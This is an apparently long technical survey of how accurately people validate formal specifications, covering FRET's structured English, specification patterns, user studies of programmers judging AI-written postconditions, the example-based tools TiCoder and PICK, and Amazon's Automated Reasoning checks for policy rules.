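In the first sentence FRET treats "when in standby mode" as a scope, and in the second it treats "when standby" as a trigger.

A NASA tutorial on the tool shows how easily this can happen. It translates an English requirement that an autopilot maintain altitude "whenever altitude hold is selected" into a FRETish requirement that begins with "if altitude_hold_selected" and has the timing "always". Under FRET's rules, once altitude hold is selected, the aircraft must maintain its altitude for the rest of the run, even if the pilot switches altitude hold off and starts to descend. A similar requirement in NASA slides from 2024 is that, in cruising mode, the autopilot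 shall always satisfy "if altitude_hold then maintain_altitude". This avoids the problem because the "if" is now inside the response, where it is an ordinary logical implication evaluated separately at every moment.

Leaving out the timing is also risky. In English, a controller that "shall satisfy" its objectives must always satisfy them, but FRET interprets the sentence as "eventually". In an aircraft engine example from *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025), the controller "shall satisfy" its control objectives if sensors are faulty while it is tracking the pilot's commands. Under FRET's reading, the controller could lose control of the engine for ten minutes and still comply by regaining it later. No finite run could violate this requirement. But 28 of the project's 42 requirements use "until" instead, and these presumably supply the missing detail.

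People who work with requirements disagree about such words. *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?* (Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 104 of them and found that they disagreed about whether "if A then B" also means that B happens only if A does. Knowing how the system behaved did not settle the disagreement. The same ambiguity misled participants in the Z experiments about the reactor's cooler. The Brown study found similar problems with "until".

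In *Automating Requirements Formalization* (2026), Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues asked three domain experts to list every reasonable way to translate existing English requirements into FRETish. The experts found 64 plausible versions of one ventilator requirement and 20 of one autopilot requirement. They were trying to find as many as they could, so ordinary readers wouldn't disagree this much. But if 64 versions are defensible, a reviewer who finds one of them reasonable at a glance has done little to check that it is the intended one.

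FRETish is still better than ordinary English because it commits the writer to one of the 64 readings, while an English requirement leaves the choice open. The diagram and simulator show which reading was chosen, but people may miss it if they read only the sentence.

### Specification patterns

FRET draws on the idea of specification patterns, which Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett catalogued in 1999. These are forms that recur in specifications from many fields. Some cover whether something occurs (always, never, or at most a certain number of times), and others cover the order in which things occur. Each pattern also has a scope, such as the whole run or the time between two events.

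The precedence pattern, "a precedes b", means that b can't happen unless a has happened first. Its formula for a whole run is

¬b W a

where W is the weak until, so a need never happen.

Even people who study temporal logic can easily choose the wrong "until". *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic* (Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 2019) gives "¬activity2 U activity1" as a correct formula for the rule that activity 2 must not happen unless activity 1 has already happened. But U requires activity 1 to happen at some point, so the formula forbids a run in which neither activity takes place, although the English rule allows one. Someone who picked the precedence pattern from a list would not have had to choose between U and W.

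FRET's "before" does much the same job. The dressing robot may report that it has finished only after dressing the person correctly, for which FRET generates

correct V ¬complete

V, called "release", means that ¬complete must hold up to and including the first moment at which "correct" is true. The precedence pattern would let "complete" and "correct" become true in the same step, but FRET's version doesn't. Neither formula restricts the robot after the first correct dressing. If one run covers a shirt and then a jacket, both formulas allow the robot to report the jacket finished while one sleeve hangs loose.

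Dwyer and colleagues found that over 90% of the 555 specifications they had collected fitted one of the patterns, and Mendoza and colleagues still cite that survey in support of controlled languages. Similarly, Farrell and colleagues could express 121 of 142 ventilator requirements (85%) in FRETish, though they wanted a way to say "for every sensor" and a natural way to describe a switch from one mode to another. However, good coverage means only that a suitable pattern usually exists. The jacket requirement fits the precedence pattern but may still be wrong.

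### The Vienna experiments

Czepa and colleagues at the University of Vienna tested whether patterns are easier to use than logic. They had 215 students, 149 on a bachelor's course and 66 on a master's, write compliance rules of the kind that laws and company policies impose. The researchers compared LTL, patterns and EPL, a language for detecting sequences of events in a stream of data. They measured whether each answer was well formed, whether it meant the right thing and how long it took. They also asked the students how easy the language was to apply and how correct they thought their answers were.

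Answers written with patterns were the most correct overall, although more advanced students seemed to do equally well with EPL. This supports using patterns for writing, which was also the harder direction in the Brown study.

Three other Vienna experiments tested reading comprehension. In the first, 216 participants understood patterns better than EPL, and EPL better than LTL. In the second, 190 participants understood pattern-based descriptions of software behaviour about as well as descriptions in plain natural language. In the third, 116 participants scored poorly with both graphical and textual patterns, with no significant difference between the two.

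These results suggest that patterns are easier to understand than temporal logic but no easier than ordinary prose. This favours controlled English, since people seem to lose little by reading the more precise version. The low scores in the third experiment are a reason not to expect too much, particularly since the participants in all four experiments were mostly computing students, who should find such material easier than most stakeholders would.

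None of the four experiments tested validation. To test it, researchers would have to give people a requirement and a FRETish sentence that does not match it, perhaps by using "upon" instead of "whenever", and count how many approve the sentence.

### FRET in practice

The evidence from industry is mostly favourable opinion. Collins Aerospace gave Farrell and colleagues 14 English requirements for the engine controller. They used FRET in discussions with the company and expanded the 14 requirements to 42, drawing on its engineers' knowledge and 20 test cases. *FRETting about Requirements* (2021) reports that the company found the FRETish versions "much more clear" and the tool useful because it "forces you to think about the actual meaning" of a requirement. These engineers had taken part in the discussions, so their praise is weak evidence of how a newcomer would read the finished sentences.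 The TCAS II follow-up study had also shown that people can prefer a notation they misread.

Giannakopoulou and colleagues observed that developers on a NASA mission at first needed help writing FRETish and understanding fine differences in what its fields mean. They improved quickly because their requirements fell into a few recurring patterns. A reviewer who sees FRETish once a year wouldn't get this practice.

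GE Aerospace has had more trouble with structured English. Its requirements tool, ASSERT, can detect conflicts and gaps, but Meng, Lorch and colleagues report in *Transforming Natural Language Requirements to Formalism Using LLMs* that it is underused because engineers find the required input hard to write. The researchers now use an AI model to translate unrestricted English into logic, and software turns the result back into English for the engineer to check.

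The dressing robot study is the most detailed account of what goes wrong. Chakraborty and colleagues started with 146 requirements from a hazard analysis, all of which an expert on the robot had already reviewed. Writing them in FRETish took ten weeks and about ten hours of discussion with that expert. The result was 117 different FRETish requirements, because some of the originals meant the same thing.

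Much of the discussion was about vague words. "Timely" became "within 30 seconds" in one requirement and "within 5 ticks" of the system's clock in another. A "high level of accuracy" in detecting possible collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. The expert based these numbers on experience with dressing experiments in the laboratory. Controlled English works as it should here, because readers who would have had no objection to "high accuracy" can see that a probability of 0.9 lets the robot miss up to one possible collision in ten. The person being dressed might well want a say in whether that is acceptable.

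Other details disappeared in translation. One requirement was that the robot listen for speech while giving audio feedback, and another was that it stop the feedback if the person speaks. Both became the same FRETish sentence, which covers only what happens once the robot has detected speech. A robot with its microphone switched off would satisfy it, just as a broken sensor satisfied all the warehouse formulas. Chakraborty and colleagues noticed this omission themselves.

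They also had a program check whether any robot could satisfy each group of requirements. It found that one requirement, which made the robot confirm a command immediately if there was any ambiguity or risk, conflicted with two others, which made it use several means of communication before confirming. It also found that the requirements did not properly specify how the robot should start. The two experts had already checked every FRETish requirement, so this is another case of people accepting errors that a machine could find. Nobody recorded how many errors the experts had caught.

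New information can also make a requirement obsolete soon after someone has formalised it. Sheridan, Becker and colleagues (2025) went through four versions of the requirements for a drone as they learned more about what it had to do.

### AI-assisted FRET

ARTEMIS, a system that Mendoza and colleagues developed at Stanford and NASA, uses an AI model to write the FRETish. The model splits an English requirement into parts and suggests several FRETish versions of each. The user confirms that the parts contain everything in the original. ARTEMIS then shows short traces, and the user accepts or rejects each one.

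This is similar to PICK, but each ARTEMIS question covers only one part of the sentence, so a trace may involve only one or two variables. ARTEMIS also looks for traces that about half of the remaining candidates permit. In one example, an aircraft must "latch an autopilot pullup" when it exceeds certain limits. The phrase leaves open when the pull-up must start and how long it must last. The model generated nine versions, and three traces were enough to settle on one.

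Translating English into logic by way of FRETish worked better than translating it directly. With one of the two AI models tested, ARTEMIS produced an acceptable formula for 1.57 times as many requirements as the best direct method. The models dated from 2025, and current ones would presumably do better with either method. ARTEMIS needed at most 11 traces per requirement, whereas an earlier tool needed up to 93.

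These counts come from simulated users, who always gave the answer that an expert's formula implied. Real people make mistakes, and one wrong answer discards the right candidate. If someone judges each trace correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of judging 11 traces correctly is 0.9¹¹, or about 31%. With three traces, it is 73%. Asking fewer questions therefore improves accuracy and saves time, but a practical tool would also need to repeat some questions to catch mistakes.

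Mendoza and colleagues consider the effort of the first step, confirming the parts, negligible, which seems optimistic. In one of their examples, the model dropped the condition that the pilot is not in control, and the user had to notice the omission. The reviewers of the A-7 tables found omissions much harder to spot than errors. As with PICK, no later trace can reveal a condition missing from every candidate.

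### A near-English language for checking AI-written code

The same approach could help people who ask an AI model for a program and can't read it. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that such users read and approve a short formal query, and that a computer then check the program against it. Their system, Astrogator, works with Ansible, a language for setting up and managing computers remotely.

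An example shows why the query is necessary. Someone asks for a program to copy a file from one path to another, meaning that both are on the remote computer. Councilman and colleagues gave this request to six AI models, and all six wrote programs that copied the file from the user's own machine instead. In Astrogator's language, a query for moving a file reads:

move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"

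The word "remote" appears twice, so a user who meant something else has a good chance of noticing.

Councilman and colleagues ask how to stop users from wrongly believing that a query matches their intent. Their safeguard is to keep specialist knowledge out of the query. For example, the Python library numpy has different package names on different operating systems, and few users would know whether "python3-numpy" is the right one. The query therefore reads "install numpy", and a trusted database supplies the package name. This makes the query much easier to judge, but the user now depends on the database and can't detect an error in it by reading the query.

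The query is also deliberately incomplete. A request to create a file may not mention who should own it, and a program that downloads code may assume that the necessary software is already installed. Users would have to know about such details in advance to spell them out. Astrogator instead works out what a program has assumed or added beyond the query, so that the user can be asked about those points in plain terms. This is sensible because the user is the one who has to judge them.

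In tests on 21 programming tasks, Astrogator verified correct programs in 83% of cases and identified incorrect ones in 92%. Both figures measure how well the software compares a program with a query, not how often a person would approve the wrong query. The tests also omitted the questions about assumptions and accepted any program that satisfied its query.

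## Programmers judging AI-written assertions with English explanations

In an experiment published in July 2026, Kaufman and Murali, with Yuriy Brun and Madeline Endres, tested programmers on a judgment much like the one Astrogator's users are asked to make. The programmers recognised about three-quarters of the correct specifications that AI models had written but caught only half of the incorrect ones, and English explanations did not measurably help. People have done better when asked about concrete examples instead of rules, though only on small problems so far.

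### What the programmers judged

An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. A postcondition is an assertion about the result of a function, so it is a small formal specification in a language that programmers already read. All 86 participants knew Python, and two-thirds were professional developers. For each question, they saw a short function, an English description of it and a postcondition. They had to decide whether the postcondition correctly described what the function does, assuming the function itself was correct.

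The researchers took 26 functions from HumanEval, a set of programming problems that OpenAI published for testing AI models. For each function they chose one correct and one incorrect postcondition from a collection that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written for an earlier study. Some participants saw a postcondition without a comment, and others saw it with one of four kinds of English comment:

- an exact comment, equivalent to the postcondition;
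- a comment that was too strict, because it added a condition;
- a comment that was too weak, because it left a condition out;
- a wrong comment, which did both.

Each person received ten questions, and the analysis covers about 720 answers.

A postcondition counted as incorrect if it rejected at least one correct result, but one that accepted wrong results could still count as correct. The experiment therefore tested whether people notice a specification that is too strong, like the warehouse formula that ruled out the robot waiting beside a seated person. It did not directly test whether they notice one that is too weak, which is usually the more dangerous fault.

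Participants rated how completely each postcondition captured the function's behaviour. For correct postconditions, Kaufman and Murali found a correlation of 0.18 between these ratings and the share of deliberately introduced bugs that each postcondition detects. They conclude that developers have an intuitive understanding of completeness. That seems generous, since this correlation accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the rankings.

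### The "common elements" example

One of the functions takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. Its correct postcondition requires the result to be sorted, to have no repeats, and to contain only elements that are in both lists. Of the participants who saw it, 92% recognised it as correct.

The incorrect postcondition goes through the first list, keeps each value that is also in the second list and occurs exactly once in the result, and sorts these values. It then checks that the sorted list equals the result. Only 10% of the participants who saw this version caught the mistake.

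| First list | Second list | Right result | Rebuilt list | Does the incorrect postcondition accept the right result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | yes |
| 1, 1, 2 | 1, 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | no |

The problem arises when the first list contains repeats, because the rebuilt list keeps them. The function's description includes two examples, and the postcondition accepts the right result in both. One example has a repeated number, but it is in the second list, where it causes no problem. A programmer who tries the postcondition on these examples will therefore approve it.

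For the lists in the bottom row, only an empty list satisfies the incorrect postcondition. If an AI model wrote a program that obeyed this postcondition, the program would have to report that the two lists have nothing in common.

An empty list always satisfies the correct postcondition, which therefore has the same gap as the "strong" specification that Lahiri describes. The 92% gave the answer that the experiment counted as right, but someone validating the specification should have objected.

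This function had the largest gap of the 26, and only about 14 people judged each postcondition, so the 10% may be one person out of ten. The pattern was reversed for a function about matching brackets, where 82% caught the incorrect postcondition but only 18% recognised the correct one.

### Accuracy, confidence and comments

The significance tests compare different things, which are easy to mix up:

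| Comparison | Result | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on correct and on incorrect postconditions | 73.9% and 49.0% | yes (p < 0.001) |
| Confidence, by whether the postcondition or the answer was right | 3.98 to 4.14 out of 5 | no |
| Accuracy with a comment and without one | no clear difference, even for exact comments | no |
| Accuracy with too-weak comments and with exact ones | odds of a right answer 42% lower with too-weak comments | yes (p = 0.037) |
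| Accuracy with too-weak comments and with none | 54.3% and 62.7% | no significant difference reported |
| Confidence with too-weak comments and with none | 4.25 and 3.99 out of 5 | yes (p = 0.005) |

The firmest result is the gap between how programmers judged correct and incorrect postconditions. Kaufman and Murali designed the experiment to study comments and did not expect this gap, but it matches the affirmation bias that the Lincoln Laboratory researchers first measured on STL rules, and there is an older precedent.

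*Understanding User Understanding* (Staats, Hong and colleagues, 2012) had 30 students in South Korea judge rules about three Java programs. The rules came from Daikon, a tool that uses data from a program's runs to infer properties that may always hold. On average, the students misjudged 9% to 32% of the correct rules and 26% to 59% of the incorrect ones, depending on the program and the group of students. Kaufman and Murali suggest that developers may be inclined to accept whatever an AI model writes, which could add to the problem. But the students made the same kind of mistake with output from Daikon, which is not a language model.

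They also suggest that finding a fault takes more mental work than confirming that a rule is right. The timings support this. Participants who caught an incorrect postcondition spent an average of 123 seconds on it, while those who accepted it spent 97. On correct postconditions, right and wrong answers took about the same time.

The evidence on comments is weaker. The experiment collected only about 140 answers for each kind of comment, so it could have missed an improvement of several percentage points. The lower accuracy with too-weak comments might also be due to chance, because the researchers made several comparisons without adjusting for how many they made, though the rise in confidence is less likely to be.

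These participants could also read the postcondition. A stakeholder who can't read it depends entirely on the comment, so an exact comment might help them much more. But they can't notice when a comment leaves out a condition, and comments that were too weak made even programmers more confident. Some developers now have an AI model, rather than a person, compare the paraphrase with the original request.

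### How ten programmers reasoned

To find out why people missed errors, the researchers asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging five postconditions each, all with exact comments. The programmers used five strategies, often several at once:

- matching each clause of the postcondition with a clause of the description;
- following the data through the postcondition step by step;
- trying an example that the postcondition accepts;
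- trying an example that it rejects;
- going by intuition.

In most cases, participants read the English first and then looked for confirmation in the code. Checking for matching clauses works well when a condition is missing, as when one participant noticed that a postcondition never required its inputs to be integers. It works badly on the "common elements" postcondition, which has a clause for everything in the description and whose only error is in how the clauses interact.

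Programmers usually looked for a failing example only after they suspected a fault. They used a failing example in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged a postcondition incorrect, and in 14 of those 18 it confirmed an earlier impression. Programmers therefore tend not to look for failing examples when an error arouses no suspicion, even though this strategy is the most likely to expose it.

Intuition played a part in 12 of the 50 answers, and 7 of those 12 were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. People may fall back on intuition when a question is hard, so this does not prove that intuition caused the errors.

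The ten programmers gave 39 right answers out of 50, or 78%. Based on their results for the same five functions, participants in the main experiment would have scored about 56% on the same mix of correct and incorrect postconditions. Ten people are too few to be sure why, but explaining each judgment aloud to a researcher may have made the programmers more careful. If so, this would support the advice in the McMaster slides that reviewers should have to write down their analysis.

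### What gets through a review

A review's usefulness depends on how accurately the reviewer judges both correct and incorrect specifications. The table assumes that 20 of every 100 specifications are incorrect and that each reviewer performs like the average participant, accepting 73.9% of the correct ones and 51% of the incorrect ones. It also shows the results if three reviewers must all agree and their mistakes are independent.

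| | No review | One reviewer | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right specifications accepted | 80 | 59 | 32 |
| Wrong specifications accepted | 20 | 10 | 3 |
| Share of accepted specifications that are wrong | 20% | 15% | 8% |

One reviewer barely improves on having none. Requiring three reviewers to all approve works better, but it rejects 60% of the good specifications (1 − 0.739³). A majority vote of the three would keep 83% of the good ones but still accept about half of the wrong ones.

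Each additional reviewer multiplies the odds that an accepted specification is wrong by 0.51/0.739, or about 0.69. It would take nine reviewers to get the share of accepted specifications that are wrong below 1%, and together they would reject 93% of the good ones.

The 20% is an assumption, and the true figure depends on who or what writes the specifications. For *AuXSpec* (2026), a study of AI-written program specifications, a researcher who knew the Lean proof language checked 300 reference problems without AI help. The review and a later proof confirmed errors in 22 of them (7.3%), mostly in the postcondition or the sample program. At that rate, about 5% of the specifications accepted by one reviewer like the participants would be wrong, compared with about 2.5% for three independent reviewers. The *AuXSpec* review was more demanding than a yes-or-no judgment, because the researcher had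 to support each reported error with a test case that exposed it and a corrected file.

### Why three reviewers may be little better than one

The Z experiments had already suggested that reviewers can misread a specification in the same way, in which case their mistakes are not independent. The "common elements" postcondition fooled 90% of the people who saw it. At that rate, three reviewers would all accept it 73% of the time (0.9³), compared with 13% at the average rate of 51%.

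Kaufman and Murali published separate figures for five functions. Participants accepted the five incorrect postconditions at rates of 90%, 82%, 40%, 25% and 18%. The average is 51%, the same as in the whole experiment, but three reviewers would all accept 27% of these postconditions, about twice the 13% expected if their judgments were independent. If a fifth of the specifications were wrong and people judged them as they judged these five functions, requiring three reviewers to accept each specification without conferring, instead of one, would only reduce the share of accepted specifications that were wrong from 16% to 14%.

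That is probably too pessimistic, because the researchers picked the five functions from the extremes, and with so few answers per postcondition, luck exaggerates the differences. Staats and colleagues found a more gradual spread of difficulty, with many rules in the middle and no more than six in any group that every student misjudged. In their study, the students who caught the hard cases tended to be better overall, so choosing good reviewers might help more than adding average ones. But neither grades nor years of experience predicted who was good, and experience did not predict accuracy in the 2026 experiment either.

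Engineers ran into the same problem when they tried to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a vote among the outputs. The method depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven programmers each wrote a version from the same requirements, and each version went through a million tests. As Ganssle recounts on his engineering blog, many versions failed on the same inputs, and the researchers rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level. Reviewers who read the same postcondition beside the same comment have at least as much in common as those programmers did, so their errors may not be independent either.

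### Asking about examples instead of rules

A programmer who misses the fault in the "common elements" postcondition could still say what the function should return for [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4]. TiCoder, a Microsoft Research tool, relies on this kind of knowledge. Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues introduced it in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) and tested it with simulated users.

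In TiCoder, the user describes a function in English, and an AI model writes several candidate programs and several tests, each consisting of an input and a proposed output. TiCoder runs every program on every test and shows the user the test that splits the programs most evenly between passing and failing. The user says that the proposed output is right, that it is wrong, or that the question makes no sense for that input. Either of the first two answers eliminates about half of the programs.

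In Lahiri's example, which uses the same "common elements" task, the English request does not mention repeats. The user is asked whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. The user says no, which rules out every program that keeps repeats.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried the method on 15 programmers. Each programmer did three short tasks, using a different AI assistant for each. In every task the assistant offered five programs, one of which was correct, and the participant had to find it or say that none was correct. The plain assistant showed all five programs at once. The other two first asked the participant about two tests, then removed the programs that conflicted with the answers. Correct answers left three or four programs.

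| | No tests | Judging a proposed output | Supplying the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done correctly | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The improvement from 40% to 84% was significant (p = 0.001), but the improvement to 64% was not, and neither were the differences in time. The lower mental load was significant for both kinds of question.

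These results are encouraging, but each percentage comes from only about 15 answers. Lahiri later described the participants as professional developers, although the 2024 paper lists nine of the 15 as academics. Part of the gain arises because the right program is easier to find among three or four than among five. That is a benefit of the tool, but it does not show that people understood the remaining programs better. The participants were also choosing programs, not validating a general rule.

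People also misjudged some examples, and a single wrong answer makes TiCoder discard every correct program. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output themselves said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it. In a different task, both proposed outputs were wrong and everyone rejected them, so people do not approve whatever they see.

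Fakhoury and colleagues ran larger tests in which the reference program answered TiCoder's questions in place of a person. When the answers included corrected outputs, the share of problems for which TiCoder's top-ranked program was right rose by about 46 percentage points on average after up to five questions. They treat this as an upper limit because the reference program never made a mistake.

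### Examples for people who cannot read the rule

The best evidence for examples comes from larger studies of PICK, the Brown University tool. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) reports how often people who used PICK ended up with the right rule and how many judgments they made.

They recruited online participants with some programming experience, 50 for each condition. Some problems used regular expressions, patterns that define which strings of characters are permitted. Others used access-control policies, which define who may do what with a document or a computer. One group chose directly from a list of four rules. The other two groups judged examples, one with the list visible and the other with it hidden.

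| Problem | Choosing from the rules | Judging examples, rules visible | Judging examples, rules hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern for words made of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Pattern for times of day | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Pattern for dates (no rule on the list was right) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Pattern for variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Access to accounting documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
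| Access to a gradebook | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Access to firewalls and servers | 46% | 60% | 64% |

On five of the seven problems, at least one of the groups that judged examples did significantly better than the group that chose from the rules. Showing the rules alongside the examples made no significant difference on any problem, which suggests that stakeholders may not need to be able to read them.

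The word problem shows why examples help. A word had to have at least two letters, with b in every even position. Of the 50 people who chose from the rules, 19 picked a pattern that permits only words of even length. The word "aba" reveals the mistake because it follows the rule but the pattern rejects it, but a reader has to think of trying a three-letter word. Even among regular users of these patterns, none of the 13 in this group solved both the word problem and the date problem.

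The date problem is especially relevant to validation because every candidate was wrong, so the right response was to reject them all. Only 26% of the people reading rules did so, compared with about two-thirds of those judging examples. This gap probably overstates the benefit of judging examples, because people who did so were also more likely to reject every rule when one was right. In the access-control problems, which always included a right rule, they were two to four times as likely as the others to reject them all.

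Ending up with nothing is a safer failure, though, because the user knows that something went wrong. Someone who picks a slightly wrong policy from a list may not find out until the policy lets the wrong person in. PICK also tolerates mistakes better than TiCoder, since it normally eliminates a rule only after two conflicting judgments. In early trials, where one conflicting judgment was enough, many participants eliminated every rule.

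Prasad and colleagues also gave 50 people, who were not required to know temporal logic, three LTL problems from the earlier Brown studies. Using PICK, they arrived at the right formula 56% of the time, compared with 43% and 44% for the trained participants in those studies. PICK's users had an easier task, though, because they chose among candidates that included the right formula, while the trained participants had to write their own.

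Judged examples can also be used to check a specification that nobody involved can read. Lahiri's method for measuring specification quality takes an approved input and output, checks that the specification accepts them, then alters the output and checks that the specification rejects the altered version. Suppose a user confirms that the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2]. The incorrect "common elements" postcondition rejects that result, so a computer can report that the postcondition is too strong. If the computer changes the result to an empty list, the postcondition that 92% of participants approved still accepts it, and is therefore too weak. One easy judgment exposes both faults, provided that the example contains a repeat and the computer tries the empty list. Lahiri considers choosing the alterations the harder part, because they have to resemble the mistakes that people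 and AI models make.

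## Amazon's automated reasoning checks: policies turned into logic and reviewed by their owners

Amazon already sells a service, Automated Reasoning checks, that uses AI models to translate an organisation's written policy into logic and then checks a chatbot's answers against that logic. The policy's owner, perhaps a personnel or compliance manager, may be unable to read the logic, and judges examples to decide whether the translation is right. The questions put to owners are sensible, but neither Amazon's research paper nor its documentation reports how often owners catch a wrong rule, and the 99% figure that Amazon quotes doesn't measure this.

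### From document to rules

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced the feature's general release in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). The policy's owner starts by uploading a document, such as a staff handbook, and an AI model extracts variables and rules from it. A variable might be "tenureMonths", a whole number with an English description. Most rules have an if-then form.

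In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues describe how software splits the document into passages and the model translates each one separately. If the output breaks the grammar of the logical language, the model is given the error and tries again. The software then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing and combines the rules.

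Owners get several aids for reviewing the result. A program flags contradictory rules and unused variables. A template turns each rule into structured English, so no AI model can embellish it. A "fidelity report" scores the translation and links every rule to the sentences that support it. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the report lets experts without technical training validate a policy. But the links only show where a rule came from, and the rule may still misstate its source.

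Reading every rule is practical only for short policies. The system produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables from a 274-page document. Reading the rules once, at a minute each, would take more than 24 hours, and An and colleagues acknowledge that interactions between complex rules make inspection hard. Owners can therefore also judge examples.

### A clause about parental leave

As a model of clear wording, AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* gives a sentence that makes full-time employees eligible for parental leave if they have "at least 12 months of continuous service". The same page contains a sample rule that, in the notation used earlier, reads

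full-time ∧ months > 12 → eligible

An AI model could easily produce the rule from the sentence, although AWS does not present it as a translation. The rule would be wrong for someone who has worked exactly 12 months, because "at least 12" has become "more than 12". Neither the rule nor the English sentence specifies whether anyone else is eligible, although most readers of the sentence would assume that nobody else is.

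AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* recommends starting with generated scenarios. The software shows the owner situations that the rules allow, beginning with those most likely to be wrong. The owner gives a thumbs up to a situation that should be possible. If it shouldn't be, the owner gives a thumbs down and explains why in ordinary English, and the software proposes rule changes for the owner to accept.

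The table shows which situations four versions of the rule allow. Everyone in it works full-time.

| Situation | Should it be possible? | If more than 12 months, eligible | If at least 12 months, eligible | Eligible if and only if more than 12 months | Eligible if and only if at least 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months, not eligible | no | allowed | ruled out | allowed | ruled out |
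| 12 months, eligible | yes | allowed | allowed | ruled out | allowed |
| 3 months, eligible | no | allowed | allowed | ruled out | ruled out |
| 24 months, eligible | yes | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |

The first row reveals the mistake about 12 months, but the second does not, even though it concerns the same employee. The sample rule allows that employee to be either eligible or ineligible, so an owner who happens to see "12 months, eligible" will rightly give a thumbs up and not discover the mistake.

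The third row is AWS's own example, and the owner should reject it. Suppose the system then repairs the sample rule by adding "only if" but keeps the mistaken "more than 12". The new rule correctly excludes the employee with three months, but it also excludes someone with exactly 12 months, a case the rules did not settle before. The service would now certify a chatbot's refusal of that person as correct. Owners should therefore look at new scenarios after every correction.

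Generated scenarios can also miss errors, because they only show situations that the rules allow. An and colleagues give an example from an airline's refund policy. Under one rule, passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, while under another, passengers who were denied boarding get one. Together, these rules make it logically impossible for anyone to be denied boarding on a flight that operated. No scenario could include such a passenger, so an owner could approve every scenario without discovering the problem.

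A question-and-answer test did reveal it. In these tests, the owner supplies a question, an answer and the expected verdict, and the service runs the whole check. For the passenger's question, the service returned "Impossible" and listed the two conflicting rules. But someone had to think of asking about denied boarding, just as the air traffic controllers had to think of flights that would reveal problems.

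### Checking answers against the rules

When a chatbot answers a question, AI models translate the exchange into premises (the facts of the case) and a claim. A solver, a program that works out what follows from logical formulas, then compares them with the rules. The main verdicts are:

- Valid: the rules and premises imply the claim.
- Invalid: they imply that the claim is false.
- Satisfiable: they imply neither.
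- Impossible: the premises contradict the rules.

The solver can find answers that plausible-sounding reasoning misses. In one example, a senior citizen with $35.40 asks about visiting a park that gives seniors a discount and sells credits cheaply. A chatbot said this was not enough, and two AI models from 2025 agreed, dismissing the credits because using them reduces the discount. The solver found that buying 15 credits brings the total to just under $35.34.

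However, the solver assumes the rules are correct. AWS describes a valid claim as "mathematically proven correct given the premises and your policy rules", so a proof can be valid even if the rules misstate the policy, for example by containing "more than 12" where the policy has "at least 12".

A Valid verdict also covers only what the variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that the service might approve "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" if no variable records whether a note is fake. The service lists the parts of an answer it could not translate, but the organisation using it has to check that list.

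### What the 99% measures

AWS has advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy". The research paper's figure is 99.4%, for what An and colleagues call soundness:

soundness = 1 − (wrong Valid verdicts ÷ all verdicts)

They tested 563 question-and-answer pairs about written policies three times each, which gave 1,689 verdicts. Ten wrongly declared an answer valid, and 10/1,689 is about 0.6%. A system that never approved anything would score 100% on this measure, so the other results matter as much:

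| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Soundness | 99.4% |
| Share of Valid verdicts that were right (169 of 179) | 94.4% |
| Share of valid answers that the service recognised (169 of 1,131) | 14.9% |
| Share of all verdicts that were right | 42.4% |

In this test, about one approval in 18 was wrong, and the service failed to approve 85% of the good answers. An and colleagues defend this trade-off by arguing that a wrong approval does more harm than referring a question to a person or having the chatbot revise its answer. That is reasonable for a bank or a hospital, but "99% accuracy" would give most people a very different idea of how often the service is right.

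The service is cautious partly because it translates each answer with three AI models and, by default, requires all three translations to agree. With a single translation, soundness was 98.4% and the service recognised 28.0% of the valid answers. This cross-check applies to the chatbot's answers, not to the policy.

The test used unreviewed rules and compared the verdicts with what the documents imply. A mistranslated rule could lower the score only if it led to a wrong approval on a test question. A missing rule would more often make the service withhold approval, which does not reduce soundness. The 99.4% score therefore does not measure the share of rules that match the policy.

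### What is known about the owners

An and colleagues came closest to a study of owners when they compared reviewed and unreviewed rules for Ryanair's refund policy, using 62 tests. The review took several person-hours, cut wrong approvals from two to none, and raised the number of valid answers recognised from 11 to 20 out of 44.

This is good evidence that human review can improve the rules, but it doesn't show how reliable the reviewers are. An and colleagues do not count the faults that the review found or missed, and they do not say that anyone from the airline took part. Only about a third of the tests were held back during the review, so the revisers could have fitted the rules to some of the others. Only 18 tests had answers that should not have been approved. Rules that wrongly approved 15% of such answers would still have about a 5% chance of approving none of the 18.

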